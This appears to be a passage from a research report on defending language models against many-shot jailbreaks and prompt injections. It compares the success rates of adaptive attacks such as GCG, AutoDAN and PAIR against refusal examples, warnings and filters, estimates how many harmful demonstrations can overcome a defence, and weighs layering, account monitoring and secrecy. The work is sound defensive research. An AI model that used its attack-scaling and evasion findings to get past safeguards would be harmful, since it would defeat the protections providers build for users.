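The most thorough test by a defence's own developers is in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. Wei and colleagues used two automated searches, GCG and AutoDAN, which use the model's probabilities to improve text attached to a harmful request. GCG optimises text placed after the request, and AutoDAN optimises text placed before it. The defence's refusal examples were in the prompt throughout both searches, so the attacks could adjust to them.

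The table gives the average success rate over three open models, Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen, calculated from the results for each model.

| Defence | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 67% |
| Self-reminder | 55% | 64% |
| One refusal example | 48% | 56% |
| Two refusal examples | 40% | 44% |

Two refusals still helped more than a written reminder did. But four in ten attacks still succeeded, compared with almost none in some of the tests with fixed attacks. The next table compares a suffix transferred from other models with one optimised directly against the defended model. Each cell gives the success rate without the defence, then with two refusals.

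| Model | Transferred suffix | Optimised suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 60% → 4% | 95% → 75% |
| Llama-2 | 21% → 0% | 38% → 20% |
| Qwen | 35% → 21% | 63% → 24% |

Adaptive attackers made the largest difference on Vicuna, where the rate with the defence in place rose from 4% to 75%. On Qwen it hardly changed, so defences don't always do badly against an adaptive attacker.

The attackers in the last column knew the refusals and could also use the model's weights. The undefended rates are higher in that column too, so access to the weights explains part of the gap. To separate the two effects, Wei and colleagues would have had to optimise a suffix on the undefended model and then test it on the defended one. Customers of a hosted model don't have the weights, so these figures overstate the risk for a commercial provider. However, each search ran for only 100 steps, and a longer search might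 succeed more often.

A third attack, PAIR, doesn't need access to the target model's weights. A second language model rewrites the request over 20 rounds, based on the target's replies. With two refusal demonstrations, PAIR's success rate fell from 59% to 48% on Vicuna, from 26% to 2% on Llama-2, from 43% to 12% on Qwen and from 20% to 2% on GPT-4. These results are encouraging for three of the four models, but Wei and colleagues don't specify whether the demonstrations were in place while PAIR was rewriting its requests, so we can't tell how far the attack adjusted to them.

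An attacker who uses harmful demonstrations may not need to run a search, since ten demonstrations succeeded 56% of the time against a defence of two example refusals.

### Adaptive tests of reminders and warnings

The closest evidence on added instructions comes from tests of prompt injections hidden in documents. Phan and colleagues developed MINE, a filter that keeps the parts of a document most relevant to the user's question and discards the rest. They then used full knowledge of the filter and its settings to design an attack, which they also ran against other defences. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3.1-70B for short and long documents.

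| Defence | Ordinary injections, short → long | Attack designed for MINE, short → long |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% → 75.5% | 90.2% → 98.9% |
| Reminder before the document | 43.1% → 81.4% | 61.1% → 98.3% |
| Warning about malicious content | 51.1% → 80.4% | 80.1% → 98.0% |
| Sandwich prompt | 29.4% → 25.5% | 16.3% → 39.8% |
| MINE | 0.6% → 0.4% | 4.8% → 23.2% |

Only the last row shows a defence against an attack designed to defeat it. The other rows show how the prompts did against a stronger attack that was not aimed at them. On short documents, the sandwich prompt did better against this attack than against ordinary injections, so the figure can't be its worst case. An injection designed to defeat the sandwich prompt might succeed much more often.

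On long documents, the reminder and the warning did almost nothing against this attack. This result is a reason to test the Cautionary Warning Defense against adaptive attackers, though it doesn't predict the outcome.

No published test pits attackers who know about the warning defence against its best-known result, a fall in attack success from 61% to 2% on Claude 2.0. Anil and colleagues varied the number of harmful demonstrations but did not change the prompts in response to the warning.

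Chen and colleagues also did not test SafeEnd against attacks designed with knowledge of it. SafeEnd lowered the success rate of PANDAS, a strengthened many-shot attack, from 96.0% to 4.9% on AdvBench with Llama-3.1-8B. This is good evidence that SafeEnd can withstand a stronger attack of the same kind, but PANDAS was not designed to get around it. The multi-turn attacks in the same tests can react to a model's replies, but they don't use knowledge of the defence either. Chen and colleagues ask for tests with more adaptive adversaries.

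A test against attackers who know about the defence would be particularly useful for SafeEnd, because SafeEnd adds the same request and refusal to every prompt and the paper prints both. Anyone who knows that a provider uses the published version knows exactly what text follows the user's question.

Results for other defences give little reason for confidence. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injections, cites one study in which tailored attacks defeated all eight injection defences and another in which they defeated most of twelve published defences.

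### How far length can overcome a defence

An attacker can respond to a refusal by adding more demonstrations, which requires no knowledge of the defence. The power law gives an estimate of how many the attacker would need. Assume that the floor K is zero and that an attack succeeds once the negative log-likelihood falls to some threshold T. Solving C · n^(−α) = T for the number of demonstrations gives:

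n = (C/T)^(1/α)

With α at 0.5, doubling C quadruples this number. The table shows the effect of larger increases in C, assuming about 270 tokens per demonstration. It starts from the earlier example, in which an attack on an undefended model needs 64 demonstrations.

| C multiplied by | Demonstrations needed | Approximate length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 256 | 69,000 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 276,000 |
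| 8 | 4,096 | 1.1 million |

The defence would have to multiply C by nearly eight to make the attack too long for a million-token context window. With a 50,000-token limit, only about 185 demonstrations fit, so raising C by 70% would be enough.

Adding demonstrations cannot overcome a defence that brings α to zero, as long as C is above the threshold. Partial reductions in α also help, because each increase in C then requires more extra demonstrations from an attacker. Doubling C multiplies the number needed by 16 when α is 0.25, compared with four when α is 0.5. This supports combining a method that lowers α, as fine-tuning did in Ackerman and Panickssery's tests on Llama, with one that only raises C.

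The tests of refusal examples, the Cautionary Warning Defense and SafeEnd measure attack success rates but don't estimate C or α, so they can't show how many demonstrations would overcome each defence. Estimating C and α for a closed model may require the provider's cooperation, because customers often can't see the model's output probabilities.

### Layering defences

A provider can use several defences at once, so that an attack must get past all of them. Reš and colleagues recommend AlcaTRAz only as one of several defences. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that a detector that scores 10% better on a fixed benchmark is typically no harder to evade on purpose, and that defenders gain more from signals that work by different mechanisms. It also suggests tracking where each piece of text came from. For a many-shot prompt, the provider could do this by checking its own record of the conversation,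 which shows that the model never wrote the earlier answers.

Layered defences can also cover each other's weaknesses. A warning that raises C forces the attacker to include more harmful demonstrations, which gives a classifier more to detect. A limit on prompt length then caps how many the attacker can add.

Combining a classifier with a warning can help less than their separate failure rates suggest, because the prompts that escape the classifier may be unusual in ways that also weaken the warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier misses 10% of many-shot prompts and the warning lets 2% of attacks through. If the two fail independently, 0.2% of attacks succeed. But if 20% of the prompts that escape the classifier also get past the warning, 2% of attacks succeed, the same as with the warning alone. An attacker who knows about both defences will look for prompts that get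 past both.

Defences can also interfere with each other when combined. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that refusal examples made some system prompts less effective. Reš and colleagues observed rare cases in which a model refused a request without AlcaTRAz but at least partly answered it with AlcaTRAz. A provider therefore has to test the combination it plans to use, including how often the combined system refuses or mishandles harmless requests.

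There is little published guidance on which combinations of defences work best. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) cites two benchmark studies, one with 19 attacks and nine defences and the other with nine of each, and neither found a defence that was best overall. It describes systematic tests of combinations as unexplored and proposes a procedure that first removes defences that harm ordinary use too much, then picks the best remaining ones at each stage of processing, and finally tests combinations across stages. Every attack gets the same number of queries to the model, to reflect the cost of queries and the risk of detection. But a good result would still depend on whether the attacks were aimed at the combination.

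### Retesting and monitoring accounts

A defence that worked at launch can weaken when the provider updates the model or someone invents a new attack. Reš and colleagues expect that their rule may need to change periodically, because the search fitted it to a fixed set of attacks. Other defences need the same attention. After each model update, a provider could rerun its tests with attacks that adapt to the current defence, and include earlier attacks to catch old weaknesses that return.

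Monitoring accounts helps because attackers usually need many attempts. If each attempt succeeds 0.2% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker needs about 350 of them for an even chance of at least one success. At 2%, the attacker needs about 35. An attacker who learns from each refusal would need fewer.

Repeated attempts also leave evidence. If a classifier flags 90% of many-shot prompts, someone who keeps trying will usually be flagged at least three times in four attempts. The provider can then restrict the account, even if the classifier misses some of the prompts.

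However, a fixed limit on flags would work badly if applied to every account. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a business sending 1,000 ordinary prompts a day would get about ten flags daily. The share of an account's prompts flagged by the classifier is a better signal, but content moderators and safety researchers would still score high because their ordinary work looks like an attack. The provider would need human review or an advance agreement for these users. Attackers can also spread their attempts over several accounts, so the value of monitoring depends partly on how hard it is to open a new one.

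### The case for and against secrecy

A provider can keep secret the wording of a warning, the refusal examples and the classifier threshold. This limits many attackers to the defence-aware level, which Reš and colleagues consider realistic for a deployed system.

The adaptive tests give some idea of how much secrecy might help a defence. On long documents, MINE let through 0.4% of ordinary injections from attackers who did not know its settings, and 23.2% of injections designed with full knowledge of the defence. Part of this gap comes from the stronger attack, which also raised the success rate without a defence from 75.5% to 98.9%, but MINE clearly lost much of its advantage once the attacker knew how it worked.

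Text-based defences are also easy to keep secret. A provider that uses refusal examples can write its own and replace them regularly. It could also choose them at random for each request, so that an attacker couldn't optimise a prompt against one fixed text. The published tests don't show how much this would help against harmful demonstrations, which don't depend on exact wording.

The main argument against relying on secrecy is that secrets get out. The Cautionary Warning Defense, SafeEnd and AlcaTRAz are already public, including the exact words or characters they add. Private wording can be leaked by staff or contractors, or by the model itself, since the model reads the added text and users sometimes get models to repeat hidden instructions. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century cryptographer, argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the system,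 provided that the key stays secret. A secret warning could serve as a key, but a poor one if the model can reveal it.

Attackers can also succeed without learning the secret. PAIR used only the model's replies and still succeeded on Vicuna nearly half the time. Adding demonstrations takes no inside knowledge either, so secrecy does nothing to prevent the attacks that the power law describes.

Too much secrecy also makes a defence harder to improve. Outside researchers can't measure how much an undisclosed defence degrades the model for ordinary users, and a customer whose labelled examples stop working can't find out why. A sensible compromise is to publish the type of defence and its test results, keep the exact wording and thresholds private, and give selected outside testers all the details. The testers could then use their knowledge of the rules to design attacks with harmful demonstrations,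 and the provider would learn how much protection it would lose in a leak.
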